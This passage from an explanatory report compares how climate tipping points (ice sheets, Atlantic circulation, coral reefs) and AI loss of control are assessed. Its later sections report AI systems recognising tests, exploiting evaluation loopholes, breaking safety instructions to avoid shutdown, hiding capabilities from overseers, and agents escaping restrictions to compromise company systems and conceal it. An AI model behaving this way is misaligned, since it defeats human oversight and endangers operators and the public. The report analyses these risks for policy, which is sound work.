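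Seventeen named experts reviewed the chapter on the status of tipping points. They included Timothy Lenton, who led the report, and Paul Pearce-Kelly, another of its editors and lead author of a study supporting the coral threshold. Another reviewer, Sebastian Bathiany, co-wrote a strong critique of attempts to predict when the Atlantic circulation might collapse. IPCC authors also assess their own papers, but they must answer every review comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they do. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science received more than 78,000 comments.

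The outside groups incorporate new research much faster. The IPCC's 2021 report could use only papers that journals had accepted by January of that year. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues cited work from 2025, including several studies still under review.

They made two judgments about each system. First, they decided collectively whether it can tip at all, using the IPCC's scales of evidence and agreement. A system gets high confidence if several independent lines of evidence point to self-sustaining change, with strong parallels in past climates and consistent results in simple and complex models. It gets medium confidence if only some models show tipping and the past record contains only weak signs of it. It gets low confidence if there is only one line of evidence, or if tipping occurs only in particular models.

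Greenland qualifies for high confidence. The ice sheet partly collapsed in the warm period before the last ice age and may have collapsed in another warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was perhaps 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Researchers also know a mechanism: as the ice melts, its surface sinks to lower, warmer altitudes, where it melts faster.

The second judgment was the temperature. In 2023 the range for Greenland was 0.8–3.0°C. After a new modelling study found that the ice sheet would melt almost completely at 3.2–3.4°C, the top of the range was raised to 3.4°C. The range therefore roughly spans the published results. It has no stated probability, so a planner can't assume a 90% chance, or any other particular chance, that the true threshold lies inside it.

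For West Antarctica they went further and advised that 1°C may be too high to be a safe long-term limit. They suggested 0.5°C as a precaution but acknowledged that the exact lower limit is hard to determine. That advice depends on glaciology and on a judgment about how much risk people should accept. Readers who want to make that judgment themselves can use the estimated range and treat 0.5°C as a recommendation.

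Unlike Kriegler and colleagues' survey, the Global Tipping Points Reports give only the collective judgment, so readers cannot tell whether an individual author would have put a threshold at 1°C or 3°C.

### The Atlantic circulation

In the Atlantic, warm, salty surface water flows north, cools, becomes denser and sinks around Greenland, then returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the surface water and make it less likely to sink. A weaker circulation also carries less salt north, which weakens it further. This feedback is the main reason to think the circulation could tip. Collapse would cool north-western Europe severely and push the tropical rain belt south. Stocker and colleagues note that the effects on tropical water supplies have received less attention than the cold in Europe, because most tipping research comes from rich northern countries.

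In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely" (0–10%). In 2021 it dropped the likelihood term and expressed medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. The IPCC had become less sure because many models seemed to make the circulation too stable, and most left out meltwater from Greenland. The new wording reflected this doubt, but it removed the only upper bound readers had on the probability. A minister comparing the two reports can't tell whether the estimated probability rose or the experts became less willing to estimate it.

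#### A date for the collapse

Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), a physicist and a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, tried to calculate when the circulation would tip. They used the fact that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose the circulation departs from its normal strength and returns to it at a rate *r* per year. If random disturbances have intensity σ, the departures have a variance of

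σ²/(2*r*),

and the correlation between one year and the next is exp(−*r*). As *r* falls towards zero, the fluctuations grow and each year resembles the previous one more closely. In the simplest type of tipping point, *r*² falls in a straight line if the pressure on the system rises steadily. An analyst can therefore extend the line to zero and read off the date.

Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They estimated that the circulation would tip in 2057, with a 95% range of 2025–2095.

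Such a calculation is sensitive to small errors in *r*. In a hypothetical example, *r* falls from 1.0 to 0.8 over 50 years, so *r*² falls from 1.0 to 0.64 and, at that rate, would reach zero in another 89 years. If *r* had actually fallen only to 0.9, *r*² would be 0.81 and would take another 213 years to reach zero. The Ditlevsens' confidence range allows for random error of this kind, but it assumes that they chose the right type of tipping point and that the temperatures track the circulation.

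Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) tested those assumptions by repeating the calculation with other temperature records and other ways of inferring the circulation's strength, and got tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. Early sea-surface records also have many gaps, and changes in how people filled them can alter the variance even if the ocean didn't change. The Ditlevsens' paper is still some evidence that the circulation has become less stable, but an assessor shouldn't quote 2057 as a forecast.

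Other evidence about the circulation's recent behaviour is conflicting. In some reconstructions, it has weakened by about 15% over 50 years, while Jens Terhaar and colleagues (2025), who inferred its strength from the heat the ocean releases, found no decline over 60 years. René van Westen and colleagues (2024) used an indicator based on how the circulation transports salt. This indicator has a clearer physical meaning than a rise in variance, and it suggested that the circulation had been losing stability for 40 years.

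#### The open letter

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers that the risk of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation had been "greatly underestimated". They thought research since 2021 showed that the IPCC had set the risk too low, and they considered it a serious possibility that the circulation would pass its tipping point within the next few decades. A year later Iceland's government classified a collapse as a national security threat, although there was no agreed estimate of its probability.

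The letter and the IPCC's statement conflict less than they appear to, because the signatories were worried about when a collapse would become inevitable, whereas the IPCC judged whether one would happen before 2100. The 2022 review estimated that a collapse would take about 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300. If the circulation passed its threshold in 2060 and took 50 years to collapse, the IPCC's statement would turn out to be true, but it would have given decision-makers no warning before 2060, when they could still have prevented the collapse.

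#### What the newer models show

Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water, and the Atlantic overturning circulation did not stop completely in any of them. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and water had to sink elsewhere to balance it. David Bonan and colleagues (2025) used observations to correct the models and projected a substantial weakening of 18–43% by 2100, far short of a collapse.

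Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined model runs that continued well beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. In many of these runs, deep mixing in the northern seas had already collapsed by the middle of this century. These percentages are not probabilities, since nobody selected the models to represent the full range of uncertainty. But they show that a projection ending in 2100 can miss most of the danger.

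Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues note that the weak circulation left in several of Baker's simulations resembles what remains after a collapse in longer simulations. They also report that models have now produced an abrupt weakening without artificially added fresh water or extreme emissions, which removes an old objection to the tipping experiments. Assessors need to define how weak the circulation must be, and for how long, to count as collapsed before they give a probability of collapse.

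A smaller collapse may come sooner. Water also sinks in the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland, and this sinking can stop while the rest of the circulation continues. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues put the likely threshold at 1.1–3.8°C of warming. One analysis they cite found abrupt weakening of the gyre in 24 of 57 models, at a median warming of about 1.5°C, though an abrupt change isn't proof of tipping. At the Paris workshop on tipping points, a participant asked whether anyone had studied the impacts of losing the gyre alone, and few people had. Focusing on total collapse can leave this less severe but possibly more likely event understudied.

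The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is writing its own review of tipping points, and its draft judgment hardly differs from the IPCC's. In slides from June 2026, Hegerl and colleagues have high confidence that the circulation will weaken and "medium confidence it will not collapse beyond 21st century". They probably mean that it will not collapse before the end of the century, but the phrase literally rules out a collapse after 2100, which would be hard to reconcile with Drijfhout's results. The final text could avoid the confusion by separating the chance of passing the threshold before 2100 from the chance of completing a collapse by then.

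### Whether coral reefs have crossed their threshold

Reef-building corals live with algae that feed them. In a marine heatwave, the corals expel the algae and turn white, and they die if the heat lasts too long or returns too soon. Seaweed can then take over the dead reef and prevent new coral from settling even if the water cools, a feedback that makes it possible for a reef to tip.

In the 2025 report, Lenton and colleagues wrote that warm-water reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point". The Guardian reported in its headline that the planet had reached its first catastrophic climate tipping point. In their chapter, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues make the narrower claim that warming has passed 1.2°C, the central estimate of the threshold. Their range for the threshold extends to 1.5°C, which is higher than the warming at the time, about 1.4°C.

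The claim depends heavily on that range. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold lies within the published range and that its probability rises linearly to the best estimate and then falls linearly. The chance that 1.4°C is already above the threshold is then 93% with the range in the 2023 and 2025 reports, but 32% with the range in the 2022 review. The best estimate in the 2023 report is 0.3°C lower than in the 2022 review, a change far larger than the long-term warming trend adds in a year.

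The reefs are in serious trouble. From 2023 to April 2025, heat severe enough to cause bleaching reached about 84% of the world's reefs, compared with about 66% in the previous global bleaching event, in 2014–17. But coral can survive such heat, and figures for global mortality were not yet available when the report came out. The best recent figure was for 2009–2018, when the world lost about 14% of its coral.

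Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were declining but told the Guardian that some might remain viable even at 2°C. He also worried that people would give up on reefs they believed were already lost. Some published research supports him. In laboratory tests, many Indo-Pacific corals passed on enough heat tolerance for their descendants to adapt to the warming that the Paris Agreement allows. A review of projection methods found that researchers disproportionately cite the ones that project the worst outcomes, which tend to be simple rules about excess heat.

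Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues discuss both studies and reply that nobody has confirmed the laboratory results on real reefs, which also suffer from pollution, overfishing and disease, and that corals are spreading to cooler waters too slowly to make up for the losses. They describe the evidence for coral tipping points as robust but the agreement among studies as only medium. Their "high confidence" applies to the claim that local and regional groups of reefs can tip, not to the claim that the world's reefs have already done so.

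Coral reefs tip one at a time, or in regional clusters when a heatwave covers a large area. The death of a reef in Indonesia doesn't cause one in Florida to die, so a single global threshold is a summary of thousands of local ones. Stocker and colleagues write more cautiously that a threshold "may have already happened in some regions". That wording is easier to defend and still alarming. Governments can also see from it that local protection, which Lenton and colleagues themselves recommend, can help the reefs that remain.

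### The argument against the phrase "tipping point"

Robert Kopp, who worked on the IPCC's sea-level chapter, thinks the tipping-point framing does more harm than good. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Kopp, Elisabeth Gilmore and colleagues object that the phrase covers processes as different as ice melting over millennia, a forest that could die back within decades, and sudden changes in politics and technology. They argue that it conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action, because the thresholds are uncertain and seem abstract.

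Experiments offer some support. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of people play a game in which everyone lost heavily unless the group contributed enough money to avoid crossing a threshold. Groups usually avoided the loss when they knew exactly where the threshold was, but cooperation usually collapsed when its location was sufficiently uncertain. Real climate thresholds are far more uncertain than those in the game, though governments have many reasons to cut emissions that the players didn't have.

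Kopp and Gilmore's group also worries that people confuse policy targets with physical limits. Governments negotiated the 1.5°C goal, and nothing in the climate changes abruptly at that temperature. Yet in the 2022 review, the best estimate of the tipping threshold for both ice sheets and for corals was exactly 1.5°C, and Lenton and colleagues call the world above it a "danger zone". A reader could reasonably infer that 1.49°C is safe, or that little is left to save at 1.6°C, although the published ranges support neither conclusion.

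Defenders of the concept reply that ordinary climate policy handles irreversible change badly. If governments wait for proof that a threshold has passed, Lenton and colleagues argue, it will be too late to act. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board made a similar case in a science brief in June 2026. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026), the board regards tipping points as a distinct problem for governments because they involve deep uncertainty, very long time horizons and changes that may be hard to reverse. (The institute helped produce the brief, and several of its scientists also worked on the Global Tipping Points Reports.)

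The defenders are right that the events need attention, but that doesn't justify calling them "tipping points". Kopp and Gilmore's group wants scientists to describe each process specifically, which wouldn't detract from research on ice sheets or ocean currents. "West Antarctica may already be committed to losing ice for centuries" contains more information than "West Antarctica is near a tipping point", and a coastal planner can use it.

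The Paris workshop accepted much of this criticism. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on climate science, began by asking the participants to sort a series of events into tipping points, abrupt changes, extremes and other official categories. Their views varied widely, even though they study these events for a living. The WCRP and IPCC report on the workshop describes the IPCC's existing definition as vague, confusing and open to conflicting uses. For communication, it advises beginning with high-impact events, which people find easier to relate to than tipping points.

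### A common definition and the IPCC's new chapter

Switzerland proposed in 2022 that the IPCC write a special report on tipping points and what they mean for habitability and resources (Geneva Environment Network, 2022). Two years later, Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2024) asked for a formal assessment to reconcile the diverging views. The group included the scientists who most often argue about the subject, among them Lenton and Gabriele Hegerl, the leader of the WCRP review. After long negotiations, governments settled on a chapter in the seventh assessment instead of a special report. The title of this chapter, chapter 8 of the physical science report, also covers abrupt changes and low-likelihood, high-impact events, so the chapter can include dangerous outcomes that don't involve tipping.

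The Paris workshop proposed "High Impact Potential" as a new name for those events. It also rewrote the IPCC's definition of tipping to describe the whole system instead of a threshold. Under the new definition, a tipping system is any component of the planet's climate, ice, oceans or living world that undergoes self-reinforcing change after crossing a critical threshold. The change must also be abrupt, "not reversible on human timescales", or both. This makes feedback essential and includes an ice sheet that melts slowly but can't regrow for thousands of years. The definition also allows for systems with several thresholds. The participants left "human timescales" and "irreversible" undefined, and didn't settle whether to write "system" or "element".

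The WCRP's draft review uses a different test. An early version, described in the workshop draft attached to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026), required a system to have at least one of six traits, including self-amplifying feedback, abruptness and a long delay between commitment and full effect. It cited Kopp and Gilmore's critique for this approach. By June 2026, Hegerl and colleagues had changed the test so that a system first needed a plausible route to severe consequences, along with some or all of self-reinforcing feedback, abruptness and irreversibility.

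The same system can meet one definition and not the other. Antarctic sea ice expanded slightly until 2014 and then shrank far below its natural range. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues still list it as uncertain, because nobody has shown that the loss sustains itself. The workshop's definition would exclude it for the same reason until there is better evidence. It could already qualify under the WCRP's draft if its abrupt decline could plausibly lead to severe consequences. The WCRP's test is more useful for deciding what an assessment should cover, since a change can be disastrous without reinforcing itself. Feedback matters more for predicting whether a change will continue after warming stops.

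More than 75 authors are working on the WCRP review, which they plan to submit to the journal Reviews of Geophysics. At the Paris workshop, they expected to finish around the middle of 2026. In July, Stocker and colleagues expected the review to appear late in the year. Hannah Liddy, who leads the work on definitions with Hegerl, told the workshop that the review did not aim to estimate the warming at which each system would tip. The authors were considering a formal survey of experts to avoid overconfidence about thresholds and risks.

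Chapter 8 is further from publication, and governments still haven't agreed on a timetable for the report. Its authors submitted a preliminary draft in February 2026 and took informal comments until early April. The workshop recommended that they use storylines and compare simulations in which a system has tipped with simulations in which it hasn't. Stocker and colleagues want these simulations in the IPCC's online atlas, so that a planner could look up, for example, how losing the Atlantic circulation would affect local rainfall.

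Many of the same people will have shaped these assessments. Anastasia Romanou leads the ocean section of the WCRP review and is a coordinating lead author for the IPCC's new physical science report. Ricarda Winkelmann led the ice chapter of the 2023 Global Tipping Points Report, helps lead the ice section of the WCRP review and is also an IPCC author. If the three assessments agree about West Antarctica, their findings won't be independent. The overlap should at least mean that the IPCC's authors know where the outside ranges came from.

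The chapter may unify the vocabulary well before it can reconcile the evidence. Stocker and colleagues report that scientists still lack consensus on whether a system that tipped in the past would do so under today's warming, at what temperature or date it might tip, and whether one collapse would trigger others. On the last question, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues assessed 20 interactions between systems and judged most, but not all, to be destabilising. Meltwater from West Antarctica, for example, might help stabilise the Atlantic circulation.

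## What the international AI assessments say about catastrophe and loss of control

People who assess advanced AI have no past loss of control to study, whereas climate scientists can study how ice sheets and ocean currents behaved in earlier warm periods. The AI systems also change a great deal between one report and the next. Between May 2024 and September 2026, the two international assessment bodies published seven documents that bear on the subject, two of them short updates. Their wording changed several times, and the reasons are not always clear.

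### Implausible, likely or somewhere in between

The interim *International AI Safety Report*, written by Yoshua Bengio's team and published in May 2024, described loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly doing harm. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human oversight. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the day were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind, but they disagreed about the future. Some thought such scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and some considered them low-likelihood risks that deserved attention because of their severity. The report added that there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood.

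The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted that some experts gave credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. It also distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI systems because they trust them too much or can no longer follow what the systems do.

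The team wrote that expert opinion on likelihood varies "greatly". The three positions were the same as in 2024 except for one word. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the third group as seeing a "modest-likelihood risk", where the 2024 wording was "low". Readers can't tell whether new evidence prompted the change or the drafters just preferred another adjective.

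The three positions are also hard to use without knowing how many experts hold each. For illustration, suppose the loss would be the 1,000-unit harm from the start of the report, and "implausible" means a probability of 0.01%, "modest" 2% and "likely" 60%. If 90% of experts hold the first view, 8% the second and 2% the third, their mean probability is about 1.4% and the expected loss is about 14 units. If the split is 40%, 40% and 20%, which fits the published sentence equally well, the mean is about 13% and the expected loss is 128 units.

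The contributors' differing views probably explain some of the vagueness. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to both, consider forecasts of human extinction from AI too unreliable for policy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, also a senior adviser to both, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", so a report without a number may have suited all three.

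Experts also disagreed about timing. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years. The team told policymakers that they might have to prepare well in advance for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing were unusually unclear.

### The February 2026 edition

Bengio's team issued two updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The October update covered new capabilities and what they implied for risk, including signs that AI models could detect when someone was testing them. The November update covered technical safeguards and companies' risk management.

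In the second full edition, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Whether it happens depends on what the systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities against their overseers, and whether they have the opportunity where they are deployed. Separating these factors helps governments even without a probability, because a ministry can do little about a model's tendencies but can limit an agent's access to, say, a power grid.

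The report still describes wide disagreement about likelihood and notes that the field lacks uncertainty estimation. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complains of "limited quantitative benchmarks".

Most ministers will read only the executive summary, which lists loss of control sixth among eight risks and covers it in three sentences. The first defines it slightly more loosely than the chapter does, requiring only "no clear path to regaining control". According to the second, "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. According to the third, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

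None of the three sentences indicates how bad the outcome could be or how likely experts think it is. The 2025 executive summary at least gave the range of opinion. It also presented the judgment about current systems as a broad consensus among experts, whereas the 2026 version states it as fact.

The third sentence also weakens the second. If models can recognise a test, failing to find a dangerous capability in tests is weaker evidence that they lack it. The second sentence could have stated this condition: "If current tests detect the relevant capabilities, today's systems lack them." The judgment was still reasonable at the time, because it did not rest only on formal tests. Anyone who gave an agent a long task in 2025 could see it make basic errors and fail to recover from them.

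### Beside cyberattacks and biological weapons

The section on loss of control was eight pages long in the 2026 edition, two pages shorter than in 2025. Its share of the chapter on risks still rose from 10% to 15% because the 2026 edition had a narrower scope, and it became the chapter's longest section. In 2025, the longest section was on the environment.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
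|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in 2025 (share of risk chapter) | 7 (7%) | 9 (9%) | 10 (10%) |
| Pages in 2026 (share of risk chapter) | 7 (13%) | 7 (13%) | 8 (15%) |
| Most direct evidence | Real attacks | Tests of the help models can give | Behaviour in experiments |
| 2026 executive summary on current systems | Attackers already use them | Some developers could not exclude that they help novices | They lack the capabilities |

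Page counts miss part of the subject here, because Bengio and colleagues discuss something close to the passive route in a separate section on human autonomy. They describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Some researchers argue that a widespread decline in people's own judgment could eventually impair their ability to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call such large-scale effects highly speculative.

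The evidence on cyberattacks includes real events. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, so the size of the harm is uncertain even with good evidence about what the systems can do.

The treatment of biological weapons is a more useful guide for anyone drafting a passage on loss of control. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Nobody had shown that a novice would succeed, and it is still hard to assess how much the need for materials and equipment holds people back.

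For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues reversed the burden of proof they had used for weapons and treated the lack of capability as established. The difference was fair, because a model might make a weapon more likely by explaining one difficult step, while an AI system would need several abilities to escape human control and remain outside it. But each improvement in those abilities makes the reassurance harder to defend, and at some point it will be more honest to say, as they did for weapons, that tests could not exclude the possibility.

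### The UN panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its July 2026 executive summary that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is malicious use by novices, in fields that range from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology. It then turns to the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The word "catastrophic" therefore covers both a wave of scams and an engineered pandemic, and the panel gives no indication of scale. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, told the experts in their survey what counted as catastrophic.

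Loss of control is the first of nine points in a section on AI agents and gets about 80 words. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency. Current oversight can't manage it adequately, because nobody has a reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The panel also describes a feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. That would make loss of control more likely, because people would be trying to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

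Both statements indicate which way the risk is changing, but not how large it is. A risk could grow significantly by rising from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%.

The evidence behind the concern is mostly experimental. AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and the panel writes that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating. The laboratory results show that a system can behave this way in situations researchers designed, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it would persist against people determined to stop it.

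Cyberattacks, by contrast, get a box of more than a page, full of measurements. On one standard test, in which an agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel lists biological misuse by private individuals and groups among its "evidence gaps", areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise such people need, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

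Loss of control is missing from that list. The panel offers the list only as examples, so the omission may mean nothing. But someone looking for the panel's main uncertainties could conclude that loss of control isn't one of them, even though the report doesn't define it or estimate its severity or probability.

In one sentence, the panel calls for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting that ensure society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This is hard to reconcile with its duty not to prescribe policy. Taken literally, it would also forbid any system with any chance of causing a catastrophe. The panel gives no argument for a threshold of zero and probably didn't intend one.

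### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. It warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and the 2026 edition added that they could even be harmful.

The UN panel adopted the term but usually describes only the danger of waiting, which is that the evidence policymakers need for good decisions may arrive too late to use. This version leaves out the damage a rushed rule can do, so it is more an argument for acting early than a dilemma. In the terms of the earlier calculation about warnings, Bengio's team gives governments a reason to consider both *F*, the loss from a false alarm, and *M*, the loss from a missed disaster, while the panel's version draws attention only to *M*.

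Evidence on AI lags for reasons that have no close parallel in climate science. The companies that build the most advanced systems hold most of the information about them, and government experts mainly see the test data that the companies choose to share. Models reach near-perfect scores on many tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a better one. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

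One partial solution is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. In an "if-then" commitment, a company promises that if a model shows a dangerous ability, it will take a specified precaution, such as delaying the release. London's flood planners similarly base the timing of their actions on how the river behaves. Twelve AI companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Unlike London's planners, AI developers own what they are monitoring, and the UN panel points out that they also define the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

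The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggestions include tougher tests in realistic environments, research on the internal workings of models, and monitoring after release, supported by shared incident databases. These measures would shorten the lag between a new danger and the evidence for it without eliminating that lag.

### How quickly a reassurance dates

The team stopped writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, before the edition was published, OpenAI announced results from a new model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team assessed the risks. Even so, when he spoke to the Guardian about the edition, he said AI agents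 were unable to carry out long-term planning.

The 2026 edition considered evidence published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods, one of the abilities they would need to escape control.

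METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a set of newer, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

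The February edition's half-hour can't be compared directly with METR's 27 hours, because "reliably" implies a higher success rate than METR's one in two. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and it would have grown by almost half in the two months between the edition's cut-off for evidence and its publication. In July the UN panel wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the trend continued. Less than five months later, METR's figure was 27 hours, or more than three working days.

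Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the agents tried to hide some of what they had done.

The February judgment may still have been right when Bengio and colleagues made it. Completing 27 hours' worth of skilled work on a set task is much easier than operating for 27 hours while people try to shut the system down, and people did halt the agents in the summer of 2026. But an official who relied on the edition's "not yet feasible" that November would have been using a description of much weaker systems.

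Reassuring findings can stay useful for longer if readers know in which direction the figures are likely to be wrong. The UN panel provided this information when it reported a test of AI research skills, in which agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour ones. The panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since the test.

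An assessment can also date a reassurance and specify which observations would invalidate it. The February 2026 assessment could have said, "As of December 2025, no system we know of can work for days without human help. If one completes several days' worth of skilled work, or breaks out of its restrictions outside a controlled experiment, readers should no longer rely on this judgment." Both events had happened by the end of November 2026.

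### Why the UN brief's refusal to give a number matters

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 thematic brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, drawing on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The panel treats the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. The panel also found that greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and conceal their actions.

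The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), says the brief does not "treat that uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable".

That clause prevents a common mistake. When experts decline to give a number, readers tend to supply their own, often one close to zero, as happened with faster ice flow after the IPCC's 2007 report. "We cannot say how likely this is" and "this is unlikely" support very different decisions, but a busy reader can take either to mean that nothing much is known to be wrong.

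The panel also writes that halting the incident is no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that people will eventually lose control of such agents. Even if that is true, people would probably still manage to stop today's weaker agents, say 90% of the time. If it is false, they would always manage it. On learning that people stopped the agents, the minister should revise the 10% to

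0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1%.

Success against weak agents is therefore barely reassuring. The incident itself is separate evidence, and how much it should worry the minister depends on its cause. If such an incident is three times as likely in a world that will lose control as in one that won't, the 10% probability of losing control rises to 25%. If it is equally likely in both, the probability stays at 10%.

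Much of the dispute over the brief is about that ratio, which Bengio's comments imply is well above one. He said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if its goals were misaligned, it was able to pursue them and nothing around it prevented this. He said a real system had now met all three conditions, and because misaligned goals had been observed before, he thought this raised serious questions about how companies train agents.

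Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. They prefer established rules of corporate liability to computational fixes. They also object to the panel's choice of this incident for its first brief and to its lack of transparency. If careless security was the main cause, the same breach could have happened whether or not people will be able to control future agents, so the ratio would be close to one.

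The panel concedes part of this in its press release, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". It considers it a graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. The two explanations can both be true, since the environment in which a company tests its agents is one of the three conditions, and the company largely controls it. But the panel also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a lot to infer from one incident and some experiments.

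A change of definition makes the brief harder to compare with earlier reports. Under the panel's September definition, people have lost control once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The February definition, from Bengio and colleagues, required that there be no clear path to regaining control. People regained control in the summer 2026 incident, so it did not meet the February definition, but it arguably met the September one for a while. An expert might, without contradiction, give loss of control a high probability under the September definition and a very low one under the February definition, so a survey or assessment can't produce a usable number unless it specifies the definition.

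Careful wording doesn't guarantee careful coverage, either. The day after the brief came out, Deccan Chronicle ran an AFP story, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), under a headline about the panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. The panel's press release had led with the risk factors for loss of control.

Better incident records could narrow the disagreement about causes. If agents also broke out of their restrictions at companies with good security, that would shift some of the explanation from carelessness to the agents' goals. According to the panel, a failure at one AI company can affect other firms and other countries, yet nobody currently sees enough of these incidents to spot every new pattern. The panel makes no recommendation, but describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable problems, including by reporting incidents and letting independent experts examine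 them.

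## Describing and estimating catastrophic AI scenarios

Assessment authors who can't give a probability for loss of control can still describe how capable AI might become, describe a disaster from start to finish, work out what AI would need in order to kill everyone, or estimate the steps towards a disaster one at a time. Researchers tried all four approaches in 2025 and 2026. AI companies also published long arguments that the risk from their own models was low, which gave outside reviewers something definite to check.

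### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four ways AI could develop.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What people still do |
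|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with unreliable results | Supply detailed prompts and context, and review the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take about a month | Set the general direction and the limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and revise their own strategic goals | Collaborate where necessary |

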